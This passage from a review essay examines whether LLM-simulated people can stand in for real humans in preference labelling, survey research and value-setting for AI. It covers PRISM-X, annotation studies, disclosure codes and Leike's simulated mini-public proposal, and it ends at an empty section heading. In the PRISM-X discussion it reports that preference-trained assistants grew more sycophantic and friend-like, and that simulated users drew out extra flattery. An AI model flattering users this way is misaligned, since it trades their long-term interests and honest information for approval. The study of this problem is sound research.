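| Personalised | Trained on PRISM ratings, with learned settings for each participant | 31% |
| Diverse | Trained on all the PRISM ratings pooled together | 30% |
| Base | No PRISM data | 22% |
| Prompted | Base model with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17% |

Each participant talked to all four assistants side by side without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this once each for a subject of their choice, something connected with their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing, which produced 8,473 conversations in total. Training on PRISM clearly helped, but adapting to each individual added very little. In a direct comparison, the personalised assistant would beat the diverse one only 51% of the time.

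The experiment also showed how training amplifies whatever judges reward. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored the two assistants trained on PRISM half a point higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. They also wrote longer replies. Participants rated replies with these traits higher, although Kirk and colleagues warn that sycophancy and acting like a friend may be bad for users in the long run. These labels came from real people, but a simulated judge can add its own errors, which training would also amplify.

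### Simulated participants in the same experiment

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-descriptions. In one condition, Sim-Judgement, the model read the real person's four conversations and then ranked the assistants. In the other, Sim-Dynamic, it held its own conversations with the four assistants before ranking them. Sim-Dynamic is closer to how a developer would use simulated users, who are meant to replace both the real conversations and the rankings.

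Over 1,855 matched trials, the assistants' overall popularity in the simulations correlated almost perfectly with the human results (0.99 for Sim-Judgement and 0.98 for Sim-Dynamic). Sim-Judgement ranked the diverse assistant above the personalised one, but real people hardly distinguished between the two.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they rest on only four assistants. Popularity also rose with reply length. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted assistant, 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained on PRISM. A judge who knew nothing about the participants but liked longer replies would probably have ranked the assistants in much the same order.

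The results differ at the level of individuals. Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings. Four assistants make six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, all divided by six. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. For a self-consistency baseline, the researchers compared the ranking each participant gave directly with one derived from that participant's ratings of the assistants.

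The table also includes two baselines derived from the human win rates. One is how well a randomly chosen participant's ranking would match another participant's. The other is how well the population's overall ranking would match individual participants' rankings if a developer used it for everyone.

| Source of the predicted ranking | τ with the person's own ranking | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
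| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Another participant (calculated) | 0.04 | 26% |
| Sim-Dynamic | 0.11 | 32% |
| Population's ranking for everyone (calculated) | 0.18 | 31% |
| Sim-Judgement | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

Sim-Dynamic ordered about 56% of pairs the way the real person did. It predicted that person's ordering better than a random stranger would have, but a single ranking applied to everyone would have ordered more pairs correctly. Sim-Judgement did somewhat better than the single ranking, but it could read what the real person had said. GPT-4o therefore extracted little information about individuals from the profiles.

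Part of Sim-Dynamic's error is unavoidable, because the simulated and real participants were judging different conversations. The self-consistency baseline is also demanding, because participants gave their ratings and rankings minutes apart. But a simulator could still exceed this baseline. Suppose people misreport their preference between two assistants at random 12% of the time. Two judgements by the same person would then agree 79% of the time, which is about the level in this experiment. A simulator that always predicted the person's real preference would match a single judgement 88% of the time.

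### Position, topics and the course of a conversation

Kirk and colleagues put the assistants in random order, so the assistant in each position should have been chosen as the best about 25% of the time. Real people were close to this, choosing the first assistant 24% of the time and the last 29% of the time. Sim-Judgement chose the first 34% of the time and the last 15% of the time. Sim-Dynamic chose the first 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time, even though its instructions were to ignore the order.

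Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any one assistant in the overall results, but many individual labels will still reflect where a reply appeared in the prompt. A developer can reduce the problem by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that change, though this requires more calls to the model.

The simulated participants also chose different topics from real people, favouring familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised certain sensitive subjects, including abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and events that happened after GPT-4o's training. Simulated participants resembled one another much more than real ones did, most of all when they discussed emotional wellbeing. Simulated survey responses show a similar lack of variety.

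The simulated users also wrote in a different style. An AI grader rated their messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for real people's messages. They flattered the assistants, confided in them more readily, and repeated phrases from their own profiles. In response, the assistants were more sycophantic, more specific, and more willing to take a clear position than they were with real users. A developer who tests an assistant only on simulated users will therefore measure behaviour somewhat different from what real users would see.

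The difference is most worrying in long conversations. Real users and the assistant reinforced each other's sycophancy. When one became more agreeable, the other tended to follow in the next message. But when a simulated user became more agreeable, the assistant became slightly less so. A safety test that relied on simulated users could therefore miss escalating flattery entirely.

### Ranking models and labelling for individuals

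The two PRISM-X findings are compatible because mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a ranking of models, as they can in a survey average. But when the same judgments are used as labels to train personal assistants, each mistake trains an assistant on a preference its user doesn't have.

Simulated judges may therefore be adequate for discarding a clearly worse model, if the developer randomises the order and has checked the simulator against people on similar models. They are much less suitable for choosing between two models of similar quality, because the gap between them can be smaller than the simulator's bias. PRISM-X doesn't support using prompted personas as a source of labels for individuals. It also doesn't show that they can rank models correctly for a particular small group, because the near-perfect correlations are for all participants together.

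Kirk and colleagues tested a common and fairly simple method, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They point to newer simulators trained specifically to imitate people, which might do better. These simulators would need the same test, with real participants judging the same assistants.

### From simulated preferences to real users

Most research on personalised assistants uses simulated people for both training and testing. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4 expanded short character descriptions into detailed personas, each with a hidden preference and a list of behaviours that would please or annoy that person. One language model played the personas and another scored the conversations. The evaluation used 100 new personas. Success in such a test shows that an assistant can discover preferences that a language model wrote down, but not that real people have preferences of that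 kind.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) also tested their model on real people. They generated more than a million simulated preferences across three tasks and trained a small Llama model to infer what a user likes from a few of that user's choices. For general questions, they used 1,500 personas built from age, location and gender. They then recruited 50 people, who made some choices of their own and then compared personalised replies with ordinary ones on 11 questions. The participants preferred the personalised replies to those of the untrained model 68% of the time, and to those of a model with simpler training 72% of the time.

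This is evidence that simulated preferences can teach a transferable skill. However, the gain was smaller than with simulated users, where the method beat the untrained model about 82% of the time. Each participant also supplied real preferences before the test. The simulated data taught the model how to use such information, so it did not have to be right about what any particular group wants. Singh and colleagues left out questions about values, concentrated on harmless recommendations, such as travel, and did not report results by group.

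Their personas were also unusually decisive. When a persona's description left it unclear which reply the persona would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description to justify the choice. This made the simulated answers much more consistent and probably helped the training, but real people often have no such detail that determines their preference.

Pluralistic alignment needs a more direct test. A developer would simulate the preferences of a group, such as women over 70, and train an assistant on them. Real members of the group would then compare it blind with an assistant trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Adding a third assistant, trained on the group's real answers, would show how much is lost by using simulated preferences instead. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the evidence that groups prefer assistants trained on their simulated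 preferences is still indirect.

### Mixing persona labels with human labels

Research on annotation comes a little closer because it tests simulated labels against the judgements of real people from different groups. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate texts as if they were people with particular demographic profiles. The table compares the typical error of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the error from giving every text the average rating. The safety scale runs from 1 to 3, and all the others run from 1 to 5.

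| Task | Simulated ratings | Average rating for every text | Did adding simulated ratings help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a dialogue | 0.49 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Offensiveness of a comment | 0.78 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Politeness of an email | 0.93 | 0.85 | Little or not at all |
| Quality of a doctor's communication | 1.02 | 0.87 | No |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues trained a model on human labels alone, or on human and simulated labels together, to predict individual annotators' ratings. To combine the two, they tried training on simulated labels first and human ones afterwards, mixing them equally, and giving more weight to simulated labels that seemed trustworthy or came from rare perspectives. No method worked best in every case. On some tasks, personas picked at random helped more than personas selected to represent different views.

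In these four tasks, simulated ratings helped in exactly the tasks where they had already beaten the average rating. Four cases are not enough to establish a rule, but a developer could easily make this comparison before adding any simulated labels. Most of the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the experiment mainly shows how to predict known people's reactions to new texts. It provides less evidence about groups without any annotators.

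How people judge a doctor's manner depends on personal experience that demographic traits barely describe. The same is probably true of how a grieving person wants an assistant to reply. Xu and colleagues recommend using simulated labels sparingly for such tasks and never as a substitute for diverse human judgements.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that personas can also make simulated annotators seem more diverse than they are. The researchers had Llama 2, a much older model, label tweets about Brexit for hate speech in the roles of six people. The personas agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the personas scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on the randomness setting, and the humans scored 0.35. In a second dataset, on abusive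 messages to chatbots, one persona resembled seven of the eight human annotators, another resembled the eighth, and the other six personas resembled none of them. Models trained on the simulated labels did worse when the researchers tested them on human labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

The main argument for simulated labels is that they cost less, so a fair test should give human and simulated data the same budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. For $100, a developer can buy 76 human comparisons of how helpful replies are, or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones.

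Three small open models were each trained on synthetic data and on human data. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. After that, performance levelled off or fell. Between $400 and $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79%, and more of its replies broke off mid-sentence. Human data helped little at these budgets, but the models kept improving as more was added. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data results on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

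Banerjee and colleagues also tried dividing $13,000 between human and synthetic comparisons, and almost every simple mixture did worse than the better source alone. Even with 95% of the money going to people, synthetic comparisons outnumbered human ones by about seven to one. The quality of the human data also mattered a great deal. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before.

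These results do not show that simulated people are good value. The personas in this study only made the opening messages more varied. A general AI judge with no persona chose the better reply, so the labels did not represent any group's preferences. Another AI judge measured the final win rates, and it may have similar biases to the judge that supplied the labels, which would favour the synthetic data. In a check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, the evaluation judge agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. This agreement is reasonable for judging general quality, but two researchers cannot represent the groups that pluralistic alignment is about.

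The study's main lesson for simulated panels is that a model can quickly learn from cheap labels what most judges agree on, and then get no further useful information from more labels.

### Choosing whom to ask

Ding and colleagues, whose method spends a limited supply of human labels where they should help most, estimate the simulator's errors by consulting other language models. Let p be the simulator's probability that a person prefers reply A, and μ the average probability given by the other models. The expected squared error of the simulated label is

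s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the simulator gives 80% and the other models average 40%, s is 0.40. If the others also give 80%, s is 0.16, so asking the person seems less worthwhile.

The method then gives extra priority to people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly:

priority = s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

U is the estimated accuracy of a person's labels, from 0 to 1. The developer chooses w, which can favour a group that matters especially for the application, and ρ, which controls how much to favour people whose labels are inaccurate. With ρ = 1, current accuracy does not affect priority. With ρ = −5, someone whose accuracy is 0.75 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone at 0.85.

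These settings involve a choice about fairness. When Ding and colleagues set ρ to 1 and doubled the weight of a tenth of the personas, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its accuracy rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the overall average fell. With the same doubled weight, setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points but almost eliminated the drop in the average.

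This method recovered 75–86% of the benefit of full labelling, compared with 50–59% for the best competing method. In absolute terms, the gap was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Thirteen human raters also ranked replies from the trained models, and placed this method's replies about level with those from full labelling. But the raters judged whether replies suited the personas rather than whether they liked the replies themselves, and the synthetic labels used in place of human ones came from the simulated users of Singh and colleagues.

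With real people, the main danger is an error that all the models share. Suppose a woman has only a 20% chance of preferring reply A, but the simulator and all the other models predict 80%. The true expected error is 0.52, but the formula gives 0.16, so the developer is unlikely to ask her. Some of the human budget should therefore go to people and comparisons picked at random within each group. Those answers can reveal shared errors and make rectification possible.

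### When human labels are unstable

The human labels treated as correct answers so far are not always consistent, even when they come from the same person. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, 20% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful different requests are, the figure was 36%, although the paired requests were only similar in meaning. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a differently worded version.

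Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of conflicting ratings. Some people have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. Others form a view on the spot and weigh different considerations when the wording or their mood changes. Some misread the task. In 44 cases of conflicting ratings for exactly the same material in PRISM, the researchers attributed more than half to the lack of a real opinion and about a third to views formed on the spot. That sample is small, and the classification relied on their own judgement.

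Random inconsistency is a less serious problem than a biased simulator. In the earlier example, the group prefers A by 54 to 46. If each person picked the wrong reply 12% of the time by accident, the expected result would be 53 to 47, which is a smaller majority but still the correct one. The simulator's 8-point error reverses the majority.

But human inconsistency is not always random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Excluding the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The consistent annotators may not be more accurate, though. Someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so excluding inconsistent annotators may partly select for people with strict views. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent,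 so there is no easy way to screen these annotators out. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting them would improve a reward model.

PRISM-X suggests that people's general wishes are more stable than their judgments of particular conversations. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Yet their ratings and rankings of the same conversations gave the same favourite only 69% of the time. Even general wishes may be unsettled for unfamiliar products. Xuan and colleagues note that many people do not yet have a clear idea of how much initiative an assistant should take.

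Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing people a few repeated or reworded comparisons. A developer could then tell whether disagreement with the simulator comes from the simulator's mistakes or from people changing their minds. She could also exclude from the training data any comparisons on which most people have no stable preference.

### Circular feedback

The models that simulate people have usually been through preference training themselves, so they may still favour what earlier annotators rewarded, even when playing someone else. If a developer uses these models' judgements to train the next assistant, the earlier annotators' tastes enter the data again, labelled as the preferences of a new group.

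Suppose 70% of a group prefers a religious reply to a grieving user, but only 30% of the earlier annotators did. If the simulator gives 60% of the weight to the group's view and 40% to the annotators', it will report that 54% of the group prefers the religious reply. A dataset of 10,000 such votes contains no new people and partly counts the earlier annotators again, though it looks like a large new sample of the group. If an assistant trained on these votes later serves as a simulator, the annotators' influence can persist into the next generation of models.

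No experiment here has measured the size of this effect, but there are signs of it. The simulated participants in PRISM-X avoided subjects that safety training discourages models from raising, and were much more agreeable than the people they represented. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without instruction training capture the behaviour and diversity of human speakers better than instruction-tuned models prompted to play users. Later training therefore seems to keep affecting how a model behaves even when it is given a persona. But these findings are about how simulated users talk, and a model could write like a polite assistant and still predict a person's preferences correctly.

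A direct test for circularity would use comparisons where a group is known to disagree with typical annotators. Researchers could have versions of the same model from before and after preference training predict the group's choices. If the later version's errors moved toward the typical annotators' preferences, that would be strong evidence of circularity. Agreement between several commercial models would not rule it out, since their developers may have trained them on similar judgements. The test requires new answers from real members of the group, collected without showing them the models' predictions.

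## What survey bodies and validation frameworks require

People who use a preference dataset, or an assistant trained on one, usually can't repeat the developer's tests, so they depend on the developer to choose suitable tests and report the results. Readers of simulated polls are in the same position, and in 2025 and 2026 the survey profession began to write rules for these polls.

### The AAPOR task force

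The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a professional body for pollsters and other survey researchers. In May 2026 it published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written by a task force from universities, polling organisations, technology companies and the Census Bureau. The report ranks the uses of AI in surveys by risk. It rates drafting questions as a manageable risk because a researcher can read the draft and correct it. It rates simulating respondents as the riskiest of the core tasks, and readers can't judge simulated answers just by reading them.

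The risk depends on what the simulated respondents are for. Researchers can use them to find broken instructions in a questionnaire before real people see it, to fill gaps in real data, or to replace real people altogether. Rothschild and colleagues worry most about replacement. They also suspect that simulations are least accurate for the people who cost the most to reach, which is where simulation would save the most money.

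They propose four criteria for evaluating any use of AI in a survey. The last column shows how each applies to the share of women over 70 who prefer the religious reply.

| Criterion | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the output suits the task | Each simulated woman picks one of the two replies, and her answers are plausible together |
| Performance | How accurate the output is, on a measure and threshold chosen in advance | The simulated share is close enough to the share among real women over 70 |
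| Sensitivity | Whether reasonable changes to the prompt, data or model change the conclusion | A reworded persona or a different model still gives a majority for the same reply |
| Reliability | Whether the same process gives the same result when repeated | A fixed set of test questions gets similar answers three months later |

In a worked example, a language model fills in party membership for a survey of American adults that didn't ask about it. To check validity, researchers would see whether the parties come out about equal overall, with women, younger people and minorities leaning Democratic. To check performance, they would compare the results with those of other statistical methods or with outside figures, since the true answers are unknown. To check sensitivity, they could give the model the questions one at a time and see whether its answers change. To check reliability, they would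 need outside figures to tell a change in public opinion from a change in the model.

The validity check in this example is easy to pass, because a model that made nearly every young woman a Democrat would still produce the expected pattern, and simulations are known to exaggerate group differences. The performance check is therefore the important one, and Rothschild and colleagues recommend including at least some real respondents to make it possible.

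The sensitivity check is a form of robustness audit. Rothschild and colleagues warn that answers can change when a persona signals a person's group through a name instead of stating it, or is written in the third person instead of the first. This matters most for small groups. Suppose a researcher tries three wordings of the persona with three models, and the share of women over 70 who prefer the religious reply ranges from 52% to 81%. If she reported only one result of 78%, readers wouldn't see how much it depends on her choice of wording and model. A narrow range would suggest that those choices matter little, but it wouldn't rule out a bias that all the versions share.

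The task force sets no universal pass mark because the right standard depends on the task and context, good performance on one task does not carry over to another, and models keep changing. This is sensible, since an error that is harmless in a pilot study could reverse a narrow majority in training data. The US health statistics center can apply one publication rule to all its percentages because they come from samples with measurable error. But researchers who set their own thresholds can choose lenient ones. Readers can judge a threshold only if researchers publish it with evidence that they set it before seeing the results.

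### What survey researchers must disclose

Under the task force's minimum standard, researchers who simulate respondents have to report:

- what the AI did, in plain language
- whether people checked its output, and how
- how many human respondents took part
- which data are synthetic.

Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI "instances", which depends on technical details and reveals little about quality. But their sample statement for a simulated study begins with the number of synthetic responses, 500. It also says that nobody can produce a margin of error from synthetic responses, which is true when there are no real people's answers to compare them with.

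A longer list of "enhanced" disclosures is meant to let other researchers reproduce a study. It includes the model and version, the dates of use, the prompts, the settings, any fine-tuning, known biases and the reason for choosing the model. The task force urges journals to require these disclosures.

The main requirements come from AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members adopted in June 2026. Under the code, AI-generated answers do not count as research participants, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". If a dataset mixes real and simulated respondents, the description must make clear that not all of them were human. AAPOR reviews the code every five years (*Your Vote Matters*, 2026).

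Disclosure doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers can comply with the code's rule on validation by stating that the information is unknown or unavailable. In the task force's sample statement, the researchers reviewed the model's specifications and the distribution of its answers, and linked to earlier validation work. Researchers could publish the same statement about a panel that was off by 20 points for women over 70.

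Pew Research Center has a stricter rule for its own work: it does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Pew does use AI to help sort open-ended answers into categories, so the rule allows AI to process people's opinions but not to supply them. Pew has measured large errors in simulated surveys, but its rule would be harder to follow for an AI developer who can't afford enough human judgements.

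ESOMAR (2025), an international association for the research industry, also announced a revised code with the International Chamber of Commerce that takes account of AI and the growing use of synthetic data. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* argues that accountability must remain shared even though clients, platforms and self-service tools now all collect data. By the same reasoning, a developer who buys simulated preferences shares responsibility with the seller for checking them, but this may be difficult because vendors often don't disclose their models or prompts.

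### Matching the evidence to the use

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, are more specific than AAPOR about what evidence each use requires:

| Use | Evidence required for each relevant group |
|---|---|
| Exploring ideas or testing questions | The averages, the spread of answers and the effects of question wording resemble those among real people |
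| Replacing a human sample in a comparison | All of the above, plus realistic relationships between answers, success at reproducing known experiments, and some real answers for correction |
| Predicting what people will do | Predictions of observed behaviour at least as accurate as simple baselines, such as the average for each demographic group |

If real people sometimes change their answers when asked again, simulated people who never do are unrealistically consistent, and a study that uses them may miss the effect of changing a question's wording.

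Kutzner and colleagues argue that most validation studies test the wrong thing, because their clients want to know what people will do and surveys record only what they say. Their example is an electricity supplier that wants drivers to charge their cars when renewable power is plentiful. The supplier should compare the simulation's predictions with meter readings, separately for households with and without their own charger.

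It is less clear what behaviour an AI developer should predict. People may keep returning to an assistant because it flatters them, so usage data could reward the sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues warned about in PRISM-X. A person's considered judgement of two replies may be a better target, even though it is only a stated preference. Kutzner and colleagues accept stated opinions as a target when the research question is about opinion.

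Under the rules of survey bodies and validation frameworks, researchers should choose the groups before looking at any results, report the worst-served group as well as the average, and keep groups in the table even when they have too few people to judge the simulation. Kutzner and colleagues say that 30 human respondents in a group are too few to support a strong claim that a simulation works or fails.

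*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly separates accuracy about individuals, accuracy about distributions, and support for the conclusions researchers want to draw. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asks whether a simulated person is more informative than a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. Outperforming that table is a useful minimum standard for a simulator that labels preferences. Kim and Cho's uncorrected Korean panel did not even beat the overall average, which is a lower standard.

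### Eleven tests on nine models

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) turned part of this framework into eleven tests and applied them to nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, using 20 sources of human data. The tests cover answers, relationships between answers and the effects of experiments. A few compare answers with outside records such as student grades, but none checks whether a simulation predicts what people will do.

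Artificial Societies, the company behind the benchmark, sells simulated audiences. Its staff helped write the companion paper by Kutzner and colleagues, and it paid the outside authors for their time. The paper discloses these interests, and the benchmark's results are unfavorable to simulation. Still, a company can benefit from setting the standard by which clients judge its products, so independent researchers should repeat the tests.

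Most models were too consistent. When real people saw the same personality item twice, they gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models repeated their answers more often than that, and Gemma did so 99% of the time. When the questions were reworded, people gave the same answer 85% of the time, while eight of the models always did. A developer could easily mistake this consistency for high-quality data.

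Doing well on one test did not mean doing well on others. Qwen's answers to one personality questionnaire came closest to the human distribution, although 38% of them would have had to change to match it. On another, Qwen had the highest rate of agreeing with both a statement and its opposite or rejecting both, at 24% compared with 8% for people.

Some models may be unsuitable for choosing between two messages in a pilot study, despite the earlier successes in predicting survey experiments. In one set of experiments, changing who delivered a political argument changed people's ratings of it by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average error in predicting these changes ranged from 0.23 points for Grok to 1.10 for Claude. For several models, the error was at least as large as the effect, and some predicted effects went in the wrong direction.

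Small groups were again the hardest to test. One dataset could have provided 400 comparisons between real and simulated answers, each for one question within one demographic group, but only one of those comparisons had enough real respondents, and in another dataset none did.

Chidichimo and colleagues give each model a scorecard instead of an overall score, and like AAPOR they set no pass mark. A single score could hide failures and tests that couldn't be run because of a model's answers. For example, Gemma failed to give a rating for the personality item "Tell the truth" in 478 of 512 attempts, apparently because it treated the phrase as an instruction. The human data were public, so memorised answers may have improved the models' results, but most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have worsened them.

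Simulated deliberation needs further tests because it is meant to show how people's opinions change. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a simulation with each survey stage of a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The results show that a discussion that looks like real deliberation, opinions that match the population's, and changes of mind caused by other participants are distinct properties. A developer who wants to use simulated deliberation to decide how an assistant should behave would therefore have to test for all three.

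### A preregistered test of one use

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested only whether simulated respondents could be used to rank new survey questions by their likely usefulness before any real person answered them. Survey designers have limited room for questions and want to avoid those that nearly everyone answers the same way.

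The researchers used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had taken part in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving it each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered these predictions and their criteria for success in July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. The survey later reached 1,161 people.

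The table shows how well the simulated and human rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column compares two random halves of the human sample, as a guide to how reliable the human ranking is.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and humans | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
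| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

All of the six rankings except those for variation and political ideology met the registered criteria. Two simple statistical predictions based on the 2025 survey ranked average answers much less accurately than the simulation, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model could have seen earlier results for them, but excluding those questions raised the simulation's correlation for average answers to 0.80.

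The same simulation was poor at estimating percentages. Its distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one for 20 of the 22 questions. 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. In a separate exercise, the simulation predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when the real figure was 56%. The simulation could therefore help researchers choose which questions to ask, but it could not replace residents' answers.

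An AI developer might want to use this method to find the comparisons that divide groups most, then collect human labels for those. This requires predicting the size of each difference, regardless of direction. The high correlations for group differences take direction into account, so a simulation can do well by correctly predicting which group will give the higher answer. When differences were ranked by size alone, the correlation was only 0.48 for city and county residents, and −0.05 for Black and white residents.

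Bafna and colleagues did not test whether their rankings lead to better questionnaires. Their personas also contained far more information than a developer would have about a group that no survey has reached. Others could still copy the preregistered design. For example, a developer could publish simulated choices between new AI replies before asking real people about them, which would rule out memorised results and show whether the simulation predicts such choices.

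### Disclosing a half-simulated preference dataset

Suppose a developer publishes 20,000 comparisons for training a reward model. Five hundred people made half of the choices, 20 each, and a language model playing census-based personas made the other half. The table uses invented figures to show what a reader would need to know.

| Fact | What the developer would report | Is it on AAPOR's lists? |
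|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | A model predicted the preferences of described people in 10,000 comparisons | Required |
| Human respondents | 500 people made the other 10,000 choices | Required |
| Validation | The model predicted 64% of the real people's choices; always picking the more popular reply would have predicted 63% | Required, but any method will do |
| Model and prompt | Model version, dates, settings and the full persona prompt | Enhanced |
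| Known biases | The model chose whichever reply came first 58% of the time | Enhanced |
| Source of each label | Every comparison is marked as human or simulated | The code requires AI-made cases to be identified |
| Labels by group | For women over 70, 12 people made 240 choices and the model made 1,000 | Only partly: researchers must supply human group sizes on request if they report results for groups |
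| Accuracy by group | For women over 70, the model predicted 55% of real choices | No, but Kutzner and colleagues ask for it |
| Earlier preference training | Whose judgements shaped the model that played the personas, if known | No: the list asks only about fine-tuning for survey tasks |

The required disclosures would not reveal the figures for women over 70, which would change how a reader sees the dataset. "Half simulated" is accurate overall, but the model made 81% of the choices attributed to this group. Its accuracy for them is 55%, with an interval of about 49% to 61% even if all 240 real choices count as independent, so it may be no better than chance.

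The developer should also explain whether the model acted as an annotator, applying a written standard such as "choose the more accurate reply", or as a respondent, predicting what a woman of 74, for example, would choose. Both roles produce the same kind of label and could be described as "AI feedback", but only the second involves a claim about what real people want.

It is unclear whether any AI developer reports all of these facts about its training data. AAPOR wrote its code for survey and public opinion research, so a company that uses simulated preferences only for training may reasonably conclude that the code doesn't apply. The labels also become harder to trace at each later stage, because a reward model combines human and simulated choices into one score, and the sources of that score aren't visible in an assistant trained on it. Developers would therefore have to pass the information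 on with both the reward model and the finished assistant. If they also released the labels with their sources marked, other researchers could train a second reward model on the human choices alone and see which preferences change.

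## Whether an accurate simulation would have the authority of real people

Even if tests show that a simulated panel answers as real women over 70 would, a developer still needs a separate justification for treating those answers as the women's own decision. This matters most when developers use simulated people to settle contested questions for everyone, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion.

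### Leike's proposal

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) distinguishes between fitting an AI system to its user's wishes and choosing the limits and defaults that apply to all users. Technology companies mostly chose those limits and defaults by themselves. Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, notes that the company's staff wrote its content policy and often disagreed about the details.

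The proposal deals with the second problem by imitating a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. It has four steps:

1. **Collect questions.** Workers pick out chatbot conversations that depend on values, such as grey areas in the content policy.
2. **Record real deliberation.** People from varied backgrounds discuss these questions, with an AI assistant to look up facts. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
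3. **Train a model to imitate them.** The developer fine-tunes a language model on the recordings, so that it learns to argue as a person with a given background would.
4. **Simulate.** For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a discussion, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise turns their views into an answer.

Leike asks for life stories because people with the same demographic traits often disagree. To check the model, the developer could ask the recorded participants how well it represents them, or compare its decisions with those of new mini-publics. Leike considers the second test the most informative and the most expensive.

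The results could then guide a chatbot. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that lets a user dispute it. Pressing the button starts a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user can read or join. If the mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the case can go to a human reviewer and then into the training data.

The best argument for the plan is that there are too many decisions for real assemblies to make. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. It could write general principles for an AI system, but it couldn't judge each of the millions of training examples to which a developer applies them. Leike calculated in 2023 that one dollar would pay for a simulated discussion that would take people dozens of hours. For most of these decisions, the realistic alternative to a simulated assembly is company staff or an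 AI judge that represents nobody in particular.

A simulated participant could also be better informed than a real one, because it could read every relevant document, including confidential ones. But people's values tend to change as they learn, and Leike regards making simulated people wiser without changing their values as a major long-term challenge. It is also hard to check a claim about what a 74-year-old woman would think after a month of study without having real women of that age do the studying.

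Leike presents the plan as a cheap approximation that should not replace human decisions, and lists serious weaknesses. The few people recorded in the second step have far more influence than anyone else. If a decision turns out badly, developers can correct the system, but no person made the decision, so no one can answer for it. Most people would not understand the technology on which the plan's legitimacy depends.

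### What simulated deliberation does so far

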